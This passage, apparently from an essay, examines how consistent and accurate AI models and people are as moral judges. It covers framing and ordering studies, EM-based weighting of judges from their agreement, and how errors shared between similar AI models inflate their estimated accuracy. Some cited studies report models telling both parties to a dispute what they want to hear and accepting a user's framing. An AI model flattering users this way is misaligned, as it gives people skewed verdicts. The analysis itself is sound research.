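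Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's numbers don't quite support their conclusion that the instructions matter more than anything else they varied. They tested changed instructions on a sample drawn equally from posts on which GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone and no one. In the full set of posts, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the least likely to change. The smaller sample therefore has a larger share of verdicts that change easily. The 55% figure is also less certain because another model had to work out which verdict each free-form answer amounted to, and two people who tried to do the same agreed with each other only 66% of the time.

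Even four models built to reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. The models in this experiment are older than the best now available, so current rates may well be lower.

### Negation

To be consistent, a judge who agrees that someone should do something must disagree that he should not do it. Elkins and Chun (2026) used this to test 16 models on 14 dilemmas in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" 30 times, and with "He should not rob the store" another 30 times.

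Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the act if it agreed with the "should" statement or disagreed with the "should not" statement. Four small models with downloadable weights endorsed the acts in the dilemmas 24% of the time when the statement said "should" and 77% of the time when it said "should not". The same change in wording raised the rate from 25% to 34% for eight commercial models from the US and lowered it from 37% to 21% for four Chinese models. On the robbery dilemma, the US models' rate rose from 40% to 98%.

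As with the two asylum judges' admission rates, the gap alone implies a minimum error. The small models' rate rose from 24% to 77%, so their average error is at least 26.5%, half of the 53-point gap. Equal rates wouldn't show that a judge is consistent, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Someone who thinks an act is permissible but optional can reject both statements without contradiction. To see whether this explained the models' answers, Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 of them, including the models' reasoning. Only one answer took that position. The readers also found that 39 of the 102 answers counted as endorsements weren't really endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the model's own reasoning opposed the act. (The models had to choose "agree" or "disagree" before writing their reasons.) Based on the readers' coding, Elkins and Chun estimate that the models as a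 group endorsed the acts 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not", so the overall rise in endorsement disappears.

Much of the 77% seems to reflect the small models' confusion about what "disagree" meant, so it would be a mistake to read it as their moral view. A panel that counts only the labels would still include wrong verdicts, but it could avoid some of them by having the model reason first. The gap between Grok 4.1's highest and lowest endorsement rates across framings was 47 percentage points without reasoning and 20 with it.

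### Ranking wrongs

Suppose a judge thinks that betraying a friend is worse than cheating in an exam, and that cheating in an exam is worse than insulting a teacher. Then, by a property called transitivity, it should also think that betraying the friend is worse than insulting the teacher. If it violates transitivity, its three comparisons are circular and at least one of them is wrong, assuming that misdeeds can be ranked at all. If a share f of such triples are circular, at least f/3 of the comparisons are wrong.

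In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models short descriptions of acts that they had sorted into six levels of severity. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. At each level, a model compared every violation with every other, 21 pairs in all, and picked the worse act in each pair. It did this twice, with the two acts in opposite orders, so the five models produced 60 sets of choices. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to "1" or "2" as its first word, rather than sampling answers.

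In 36 of the 60 sets, the options to which the model assigned the higher probability fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets did so when every choice had to have a probability of at least 90%, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. A judge who flipped a coin for each pair would produce a complete ranking only about once in 400 sets, so these models' choices have some structure.

But the structure depends on the order of the options. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the two acts changed the ranking or which of the model's verdicts contradicted each other. In one case, the swap moved physical harm from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to second from the bottom.

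Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over all 12 of its sets, as researchers often do. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. This can happen because averaging hides reversals. If a model has a 90% probability of picking act A as worse when A comes first and 30% when A comes second, the average of 60% looks like a mild preference for A, even though the model reversed its verdict when the order changed.

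Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to cancel a habit of picking the first option, and a panel could do the same. But a panel that asks each question once won't get the average model's verdict, so it can't rely on the average model's consistency. The shared ranking may be weak evidence about principles, since human raters had scored the physical harms as more severe than the disloyal acts at every level. And a model could get a perfect score on the transitivity test by always choosing the longer description.

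### How often people reverse themselves

People contradict themselves too. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later with new names for the characters. On average, 14% of the verdicts switched between "should do it" and "should not". The rate was lowest (8%) for killing a patient to transplant the organs and highest (20%) for a dilemma involving gas. By the f/2 rule, at least 7% of their verdicts were wrong.

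About half the participants reversed at least one verdict, mostly on only one or two dilemmas. Few seem to have changed their minds for good reasons. A considered change of mind should last, but people who had reversed a verdict were more likely to reverse it again in a third round. Participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion accounted for only about 19% of the reversals.

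Two papers on kidney allocation repeated their cases more times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, 82 people departed from their own usual choice no more than 1% of the time on three uncontroversial repeated cases, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found rates of 6% to 20% among 404 people who completed at least three sessions, with higher rates for cases with more trade-offs.

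These percentages count how often people gave their less common answer, not how often pairs of answers conflicted, so the f/2 rule would understate the errors here. If there is one right answer, someone who chooses patient A 86% of the time and patient B 14% of the time is wrong at least 14% of the time, and 86% of the time if the right answer is B.

Presentation affects people's verdicts as well. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveyed experiments in which people judged the same cases in different orders. Order affected verdicts on marginal cases but not clear ones, and people seemed readier to become stricter as they went on than to become more lenient. Philosophers showed the effect too. The survey found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but its author still thinks the effect is real. In the one experiment on wording that the survey covers, people judged a runaway-trolley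 case differently when the options described who would be saved instead of who would die. Other supposed influences look much weaker. The survey also reviewed experiments that used tricks such as foul smells to disgust people, and its author doubts that disgust changes moral verdicts at all.

These studies can't settle whether people or AI models are more consistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants had a week to forget their answers or come across new influences, while the models started afresh each time. The dilemmas also differed, and their difficulty greatly affects consistency. A fair test would give both groups the same pairs of questions.

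### When a changed verdict isn't an error

The minimum error rate depends on the assumption that both questions have the same correct answer. That assumption is safe when the tester repeats a question or swaps the options, but much less safe when she rewrites a story. If a narrator adds that most people he talked to think he overreacted, those people may know more about the incident than the judge does, and a good judge might well take their opinion into account.

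Even the point-of-view rewrites may have changed something relevant. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten posts and thought all of them preserved the core conflict, but the researchers grant that a new point of view can subtly alter how deliberate an act or how close a relationship seems. The rewriting also changed the question from whether the poster was "the asshole" to whether the poster was "at fault". Someone who makes an honest mistake can be at fault without being an asshole. If differences like these explained a third of the changed verdicts, the remaining 16.2% would imply a minimum error of 8.1% instead of 12.2%.

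*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that calling a detail morally irrelevant is itself a moral claim. The order of the options is irrelevant under almost any moral theory. But whether it matters that a victim is a relative or a stranger depends on the theory, so a tester who swapped one for the other and counted a changed verdict as inconsistent would be testing agreement with her own theory.

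Reversals are hardest to interpret in cases that may have no single right answer. If two kidney patients have equally strong claims, a person can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without making a mistake. Most reversals happen in cases like these, so most of the evidence of error comes from questions where it's least clear that there is an error. People hardly ever reversed themselves on the uncontroversial kidney cases, and in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed several times as often as verdicts blaming the other party. Someone who thinks that hard moral questions have answers can accept the higher minimum error rates, but anyone else should calculate the minimum from the clear cases, where it is close to zero.

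Allowing the reply "no determinate answer" also helps in testing consistency. If a judge has that option and still answers the same question "permissible" one day and "impermissible" the next, at least one of its verdicts is wrong whatever the truth is, and both are wrong if the question has no determinate answer.

The rule still applies when someone changes their mind for a good reason. If the target is a moral fact, their earlier verdict was still wrong, although the later one is the better guide to their current accuracy. If the target is the person's own considered view, that view may itself have changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' choices came to depend on fewer of the patients' features over the sessions, while other participants' choices seemed to vary at random. The choices alone don't show whether people who relied on fewer features had worked out what mattered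 or were getting tired of the survey.

### Making a model more consistent without making it more accurate

Training a model to pass one consistency test may not make it more consistent in other ways. Fluri and colleagues tried a simpler fix, telling GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its negation. Serious contradictions between a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious contradictions between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

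In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tested whether a model that learned to argue well would also make good moral judgments, as they hoped. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that no action could fulfil both of the conflicting duties as they had encoded them. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, then wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. If its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.

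The training made the model more decisive. It used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer concessions. The researchers then gave it new questions from three existing benchmarks:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed when the options swap places, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| The same, clear dilemmas | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable, from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
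| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |

After training, order reversals on ambiguous dilemmas fell by more than half, but accuracy on the fables also fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). The model was about as likely as before to tell both parties to a dispute what they wanted to hear. The framing scores in the table are the model's ratings of its own replies. A larger model from the same family found far more cases of accepted framing (54.3% before training and 58.6% after), but both sets of scores rose.

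Even without training, reversals on ambiguous dilemmas fell to 2.1% when the researchers put four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases, and it called 32 of 587 clear dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. Two variants of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, produced similar gains in consistency, but neither reduced the model's tendency to side with the narrator.

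The experiment used only one small model and ran each version of the training once. The fables have an answer key, but choosing the moral that matches a fable may depend as much on reading comprehension as on moral judgment. The researchers measured consistency on the dilemmas and accuracy on the fables, so we don't know whether the model's verdicts on the dilemmas got better or worse. Still, the results show that order consistency can improve greatly without any improvement in accuracy, so it can't be used as a stand-in for accuracy. They don't show that consistency harms accuracy.

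When a model reverses its verdict on a two-option question, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. If training makes it settle on one answer, it becomes right in both orders or wrong in both. The fall in reversals from 14.3% to 6.6% could therefore have raised or lowered the model's accuracy on those dilemmas by up to 3.85 percentage points, even if its other verdicts stayed the same. The highest accuracy compatible with its reversals rose from 92.9% to 96.7%. A panel that mistook this maximum for an estimate of accuracy would raise the model's log-odds weight from 2.56 to 3.38, even if the model had settled on the wrong answer every time.

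## Estimating accuracy from agreement among judges

Consistency tests only put a ceiling on a judge's accuracy. Agreement between different judges is more informative. If two students take the same exam in separate rooms and give mostly the same answers, they probably both know the subject, because students who are guessing rarely choose the same answers. With at least three judges and some strong assumptions, a tester can use their agreement to estimate each judge's accuracy without an answer key.

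### The three-judge calculation

Suppose an AI, a nurse and a chaplain each give a yes-or-no verdict on the same 100 cases. Assume that every case has a correct answer, and that each judge is equally accurate whether that answer is yes or no. Assume conditional independence too. Two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

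The algebra is simpler with c = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge who flips a coin and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. The equation then becomes

2a − 1 = c₁c₂

One pair of judges isn't enough, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. If the AI and the nurse agree on 74% of cases, the AI could be 90% accurate and the nurse 80%. But they could also both be about 85% accurate, or the AI could be perfect and the nurse right 74% of the time. Adding the chaplain gives two more pairs:

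| Pair | Agreement rate | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and nurse | 74% | 0.48 |
| AI and chaplain | 66% | 0.32 |
| Nurse and chaplain | 62% | 0.24 |

To find the AI's accuracy, multiply the two values that involve the AI and divide by the one that doesn't. The nurse's and the chaplain's unknowns cancel, leaving

c² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So the AI's c is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 gives the nurse a c of 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%. Dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives the chaplain a c of 0.4, which is an accuracy of 70%.

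The method needs many cases because, with only 100, each agreement rate has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. If the nurse and the chaplain had agreed on 67 cases instead of 62, the AI's estimated accuracy would fall to 84%. If they had agreed on 57, it would exceed 100%, which is impossible. With 2,500 cases the standard error is about 1 point, but a one-point error in the nurse and chaplain's agreement rate would still move the AI's estimate to 88% or 92%. On the panel of one AI and three people, that error could change whether the AI's estimate reaches the 89.1% it needed to overrule everyone else.

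### Assuming that the judges beat chance

The equation c² = 0.64 has a second solution, −0.8. If the AI's c is −0.8, the nurse's is −0.6 and the chaplain's −0.4, so the three are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. These accuracies give the same agreement rates as before. For instance, the AI and the nurse would still agree on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 74% of the cases. More cases wouldn't show which solution is correct, because reversing all the judges' verdicts leaves their agreements unchanged.

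Testers pick the solution with the higher accuracies because they assume that the judges do better than chance. That assumption is reasonable for a broad mixture of mostly easy moral questions, but less safe for questions on which a whole society may have gone wrong. Suppose three slaveholders judge how an owner may treat slaves, and they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The calculation would estimate their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%, and the log-odds rule would give the most weight to the worst of them.

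If one judge usually disagrees with the others, the tester has to decide which side is usually right. Suppose the AI and the nurse still agree on 74% of cases, but the chaplain agrees with the AI on 34% and with the nurse on 38%. Either the AI and the nurse are good judges and the chaplain is right 30% of the time, or the chaplain is right 70% of the time and the AI and the nurse are wrong on most cases.

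Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* that the ambiguity can disappear when questions have three or more possible answers. With three options, two judges who are each right two-thirds of the time, and otherwise pick a wrong option at random, will agree on half the questions. Two judges who are always wrong, and choose at random between the two wrong options, will also agree on half. But three judges who are right two-thirds of the time will all agree on 31% of the questions, while three who are always wrong will all agree on only 25%. A tester who looks at agreement among triples as well as pairs can therefore tell good judges from bad ones.

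The proof assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, and moral errors probably aren't. If nobody was at fault in a quarrel, judges who get it wrong are more likely to blame whoever was ruder than to pick a culprit at random. So this solves the problem in principle, but I don't expect it to work for most moral questions.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Few judges are equally accurate about wrong acts and innocent ones. A strict judge may catch nearly every wrong act but also condemn many innocent ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a latent-class model that allows for this difference in accuracy. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and record different answers, and nobody knew which was true.

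The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The first set, the prevalences, are the shares of questions for which each answer is correct. The second set is a confusion matrix for each judge, a table of how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. A tester who knew all these numbers could find the answer most likely to be correct for a question by simple multiplication.

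Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), work through an example with three people labelling the meanings of words. The same numbers work for moral verdicts. Suppose 20% of acts are permissible, and the judges behave like this:

| Judge | Says "permissible" when the act is permissible | Says "permissible" when it is impermissible | Verdict on this act |
|---|---|---|---|
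| AI | 75% | 40% | Permissible |
| Nurse | 65% | 30% | Permissible |
| Chaplain | 90% | 20% | Impermissible |

For each possible answer, multiply its prevalence by the chance of each verdict:

permissible: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

impermissible: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

There is therefore an 89% probability that the act is impermissible, even though two of the three judges called it permissible. The probability is this high partly because impermissible acts are more common than permissible ones. If half of all acts were permissible, it would be 66%.

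A judge who answers "impermissible" to everything can get a high weight under the simple log-odds rule. Using confusion matrices also solves this problem. In the full model, this judge's verdict is equally likely whichever answer is correct, so it multiplies both products by the same number and doesn't change the result.

### Estimating everything at once

To infer the correct answers, a tester needs the confusion matrices, which can't be filled in without those answers. Dawid and Skene addressed this problem with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the matrices. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the steps for researchers who use several language models to label the same texts.

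In the expectation step, or E-step, the tester treats the current prevalences and confusion matrices as correct. For every question i and every possible answer k, she calculates

P(i, k) ∝ prevalence of k × (chance that judge 1 gives the verdict it gave, if k is correct) × (the same for judge 2) × …

and scales the results so that each question's probabilities add up to 1. This is the calculation in the table above.

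In the maximisation step, or M-step, she treats those probabilities as correct and updates the other numbers:

prevalence of k = average of P(i, k) over all questions

chance that judge j says v when k is correct = (sum of P(i, k) over questions where j said v) / (sum of P(i, k) over all questions)

A question that is 89% likely to have the answer "impermissible" counts as 0.89 of an impermissible case and 0.11 of a permissible one. She then goes back to the E-step and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

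The 100 cases from the three-judge calculation show how this goes. Their agreement rates imply that the judges were unanimous on 51 cases. The chaplain dissented alone on 23, the nurse on 15 and the AI on 11. To keep the arithmetic short, give each judge a single accuracy and fix the prevalences at 50%. A natural starting guess is that the majority is always right:

| Stage | AI | Nurse | Chaplain |
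|---|---|---|---|
| Start: agreement with the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| Where the rounds lead | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Agreement with the majority overstates the accuracy of the nurse and the chaplain because each judge's own vote helps to make the majority. EM corrects this by giving some majorities a lower probability of being right than others. In the first round, a unanimous verdict gets a probability of 99%, while the nurse and the chaplain get only 70% when they outvote the AI. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and the table shows how slowly it converges.

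At least three judges are necessary here too. With J judges and K possible answers, the full model has (JK + 1)(K − 1) free parameters, as *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) counts them. For yes-or-no questions, that is 2J + 1. The data are the shares of questions with each pattern of verdicts, which give 2ᴶ − 1 independent numbers. Two judges provide 3 numbers for 5 unknowns, and three judges provide 7 for 7. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains how the joint answers of three judges can determine all the parameters. But with yes-or-no questions and only three judges, no numbers are left to check whether the model's assumptions hold. Four judges provide 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, which leaves 6 for checking.

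Even with many judges, nothing in the formulas marks either hidden category as "permissible", so swapping the two and changing the confusion matrices to match fits the data equally well. Statisticians call this label switching, and it is the same problem as choosing between accuracies of 90% and 10%. A common remedy is to start EM from matrices in which every judge is mostly right. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) used this start, which gave better fits on held-out data than the best of 30 random ones. The choice is sensible, but it assumes that the judges are good, so a later finding that they are better than chance reflects that assumption.

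EM can also settle on a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution that fits the data best. Rozza and colleagues found a case where this would have selected a much worse solution. They were estimating the accuracies of nine language models, each of which had given one answer per question. When EM started by assuming 60% accuracy for every model, combining the models' answers with the resulting weights got about 72% of test questions right. When it started from 30%, the solution fitted the data better but got only 8% or 9% right.

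Small panels were even more fragile. Under one way of counting the evidence, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels collapsed to an average accuracy of 16%. The researchers could have spotted most of these failures without an answer key, because the collapsed solutions matched the most popular answer on only 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others. This check works well for factual questions, but relying on it for moral questions requires assuming that the popular answer is usually right.

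### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists had a problem similar to the doctors'. A fieldworker who interviews people about their culture doesn't know the culture's answers or which people know the culture well. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) proposed estimating both from the pattern of agreement. In their model, each informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, called cultural competence, and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions, an informant's accuracy p is then D + (1 − D)/2, so D = 2p − 1. This makes D the same as c, and the equation for how often two informants agree is the same as in the three-judge calculation.

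Romney and colleagues' model differs from Dawid and Skene's mainly in that its hidden answers are the ones a culture shares. They wanted to know what the culture holds, so an informant is "correct" when they give the shared answer. Their model also excludes negative competence, which would describe someone who reliably gives wrong answers.

Researchers checked the method on questions with known answers. Forty-one students took a true-or-false quiz of 40 general-knowledge questions, and the competences estimated from their agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from their real scores. Using the estimates as weights, the researchers recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four of the students, two strong and two weak, they still recovered 37. They calculated that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7, or 85% accuracy, are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no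 questions with 99% confidence.

The full group of students got only one answer wrong, on a question about the film *Spartacus*. Most of them thought that the star's last name was Burton, which led the model to the same wrong answer. The model's probabilities for the quiz answers were all close to 0 or 1, and it gave this wrong answer a probability close to 1. The researchers admit that they can never guard completely against errors of this kind.

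All of this assumes that the informants share a single answer key, and Romney and colleagues have a test for that. If they do, each pair's value of 2a − 1 is the product of their two competences, so a single list of competences should reproduce the whole table of agreements. The test uses factor analysis, which finds the list of numbers whose products best reproduce the table, then a second list for whatever remains, and so on. If the informants share one key, every number on the first list should be positive, and that list should account for several times as much of the variation as the second.

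Susan Weller, one of the researchers, had asked people in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. For 24 people's answers about which diseases were contagious, the first list accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. Everyone agreed that measles was contagious and arthritis wasn't. For 23 people's answers about which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the two lists accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the numbers on the first list were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople shared no coherent beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Without shared beliefs, there is no answer key and therefore no competence to estimate.

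Anyone who wants to weight moral judges by their agreement should run this test first, and stop if it fails. Passing is weaker evidence, because it only shows that some single factor explains the agreement. That factor could be a shared bias rather than accuracy, as with the slaveholders, who would pass the test.

### Which reading fits moral verdicts

Both models infer a set of answers, and the arithmetic is the same whether a tester calls those answers the truth or the culture's view. They are the answers that best explain why the judges agree. For the students, the inferred answers were mostly correct because most of the students had learned the facts, but the inferred answer to the question about *Spartacus* was a shared misconception.

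The cultural reading fits moral verdicts well if the target is what a community believes. Competence then means knowing how one's community sees a case. Romney and colleagues mention a study that used consensus methods this way to examine how parents view different ways of disciplining children. A person's closeness to the consensus helped predict whether the family used corporal punishment.

Gürkan and Suchow, in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (2022), applied a consensus model to a nonmoral norm that works much like a moral one. They studied over 173,000 ratings from a Reddit community whose members rate the attractiveness of faces on a fixed scale, and whose moderators warn people who rate too high or too low. They extended the model so that competence could grow with practice, and found that experience in the community mattered for learning the norm.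 Competence here means rating faces as the moderators want. Few people would say that a competent member sees beauty more accurately than an outsider, and calling a judge morally accurate because it matches a consensus raises the same doubt.

A moral realist must also assume that the moral facts make the judges agree. This is plausible for some questions. Perhaps people everywhere condemn torturing someone for fun because it is so obviously wrong. But a shared upbringing, or shared training text for AI models, would produce the same agreement, and the judges could then share errors too. We can't tell from the verdicts which explanation is right, so I think we should assume by default that agreement comes from shared culture or training. Accuracy estimated from agreement measures how well a judge tracks the panel's shared view. Claiming that it also measures how well the judge tracks the moral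 facts requires a separate argument.

Researchers who work with moral verdicts are often careful not to treat the majority's verdict as the moral truth. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), for example, compares AI models with the majority of its human annotators, but only as a "pragmatic comparison point".

Moral questions also vary a great deal in difficulty, whereas the simple models give each judge one accuracy for all of them. Suppose half the cases are clear and half contested. As in the earlier example, the AI is right on 98% of clear cases and 60% of contested ones, and the nurse on 90% and 70%. The chaplain is right on 90% and 60%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, the three-judge calculation goes wrong:

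| Judge | Real average accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 79% | 84% |
| Nurse | 80% | 81% |
| Chaplain | 75% | 79% |

All three estimates are too high, and the AI now ranks above the nurse. Everyone does well on the clear cases, so the judges agree there more often than their average accuracies would predict, which inflates the estimates. The AI's estimate rises most because the AI is best at the clear cases. Romney and colleagues report that in simulations their method held up under fairly large differences in difficulty. That may be true for recovering the answers, but here a difference of a few points determines which judge gets more weight.

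Some models, such as GLAD, include question difficulty. GLAD gives each judge an ability α and each question an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a question with an easiness of 1, but only 60% of the time when the easiness is 0.2. GLAD still ranks the judges in the same order on every question, so it couldn't represent an AI that beats the nurse on clear cases and loses to her on contested ones. Analysing clear and contested cases separately would be simpler, if the tester can sort them without relying on the same judges' agreement.

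### How well the estimates work

The best recent test of these methods on AI models used factual questions. Rozza and colleagues gave nine small language models 1,560 questions on subjects such as law, biology, arithmetic and everyday situations. They split the questions in half ten times, estimated each model's accuracy from one half and used the resulting log-odds weights on the other. They compared three ways of setting the weights. They also compared counting a single answer from each model with sampling eight answers and keeping the whole spread:

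| Source of the weights | Correct with one answer per model | Correct with eight samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Agreement among the models | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| The answer key | 73.3% | 76.2% |

Weights from agreement did about as well as weights from the answer key, and with eight samples they also beat the best single model, which scored 75.0%. The scores from the two sets of weights differed by 0.6 points (95% interval −0.6 to +2.0, allowing for refitting). So the researchers found no advantage in having the key, but they couldn't show that the two methods are equivalent.

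Weighting judges by their agreement with one another can recover right answers that a majority vote misses. On questions where at least one model had the right answer but it wasn't the clear favourite, agreement-based weights with eight samples found it 55.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a plain majority vote. But a minority can win only if its members have gained enough weight by agreeing with other judges on other questions. A moral reformer who disagrees with everyone on many questions never gains that weight, and so loses even on the questions where the reformer is right.

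The combined answers were better than the estimates used to produce them. On the multiple-choice questions, Rozza and colleagues also tried a rival method that works out accuracies from the table of pairwise agreements, much like the three-judge calculation. It ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by 14 percentage points on average. The main method was also badly overconfident. Its average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, but it was right 76.9% of the time. The models shared errors more often than independent judges would. Such estimates might be good enough for deciding which judges to trust more, but not for finding out how often an AI is right.

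The nine models' accuracy also ranged from 24% to 75%, so weighting had more room to help than it would with a panel of similar judges. Nobody can repeat the comparison for contested moral questions, because there is no answer key to fill in the bottom row of the table.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use these methods on moral data. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) fitted a variant of Dawid and Skene's model to people's labels of the moral values in texts. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues pooled AI models' verdicts. They took 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used, and had a model summarise each one neutrally. Several models then scored how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 1, under each of five moral outlooks, including utilitarianism and common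 sense.

Because the models gave scores from 0 to 1 instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the researchers replaced each model's confusion matrix with two bell curves cut off at 0 and 1, one for its scores on acceptable conduct and one for its scores on unacceptable conduct. They used EM to estimate the curves and the collective verdicts together. GPT-4o mini's scores averaged 0.66 for conduct that was acceptable under the collective verdict and 0.42 for the rest. Those of Llama 2 13B, an older model with downloadable weights, averaged 0.53 and 0.40. Its two curves overlapped more, so its scores had less influence on the collective verdicts.

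To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake judge that scored every case 0 or 1 at random. When they simply averaged the scores, the fake judge matched the collective verdict better than any real model did, because its extreme scores outweighed the real models' moderate ones. With EM, the fake judge had little influence. The method can therefore screen out noise, but it would not remove a bias that all the models shared.

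The researchers say they are seeking "coherence over correctness", and they leave open what would make one moral consensus better than another. They adjusted how Llama 2 13B represents the words for two of the outlooks, to bring it closer to the consensus. On deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, its agreement score rose from 38 to 59 out of 100. The score measures agreement with the consensus, so the increase doesn't show that Llama 2 became a better moral judge. When the researchers pooled four Llama models alone, agreement was so weak that the same adjustment failed.

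Estimates from agreement can also differ between judges who are equally good. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) discusses Weller's finding that cultural consensus models estimate different competences, sometimes very different ones, even when everyone's real competence is the same, because some judges are luckier with the questions. Suppose 20 judges each have a 75% chance of being right on any question, and they answer 40 questions. The best of them will typically score about 88% and the worst about 62%. Their log-odds weights would be 2.0 and 0.5, so one judge's vote would count four times as much as another's even though they are equally good. This would happen even if the judges were scored against a perfect answer key, and estimates from agreement are noisier than that.

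*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* provides a statistical test of whether estimated competences vary more than they would among identical judges, with cut-offs for data sets of different sizes. If they don't, the tester has no evidence that any judge is better than the others, and no reason yet to weight them differently.

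## Checking for shared errors and rival moral communities

The methods in the previous section assume conditional independence. When judges share errors, meaning that they get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance, these methods count the errors as evidence of accuracy and can rate the worst judges highest.

### How shared errors reverse a ranking

Suppose a hospital asks two AI models and one person to judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Each AI is right on 70% of them and the person on 80%. The AIs had similar training and give the same verdict on 95% of cases. The person's errors are independent of theirs, so she agrees with each AI on 62% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

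The hospital sees only the agreement rates. In the three-judge formula, the value of 2a − 1 is 0.90 for the two AIs and 0.24 for the person with either AI, which gives

AI: c² = 0.90 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.90, so c = 0.95

person: c² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.90 = 0.064, so c = 0.25

| Judge | Real accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI | 70% | 97% |
| Person | 80% | 63% |

Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on only 58% of cases. To agree on 95%, independent judges have to be nearly perfect (or nearly always wrong), so the formula estimates that the AIs are nearly perfect. The person disagrees with them on 38% of cases, and the formula attributes almost all of those disagreements to her mistakes. In fact, both AIs are wrong on 275 of the 1,000 cases, and she is right on 220 of those, so each of these 220 correct verdicts lowers her estimated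 accuracy.

If the hospital turns these estimates into weights, the AIs outvote the person whenever they agree with each other. The panel is then right on 71.5% of cases, while the person alone would be right on 80%. Collecting more cases wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a panel with 97% accurate AIs and a 63% accurate person, all erring independently, would produce the same agreement rates.

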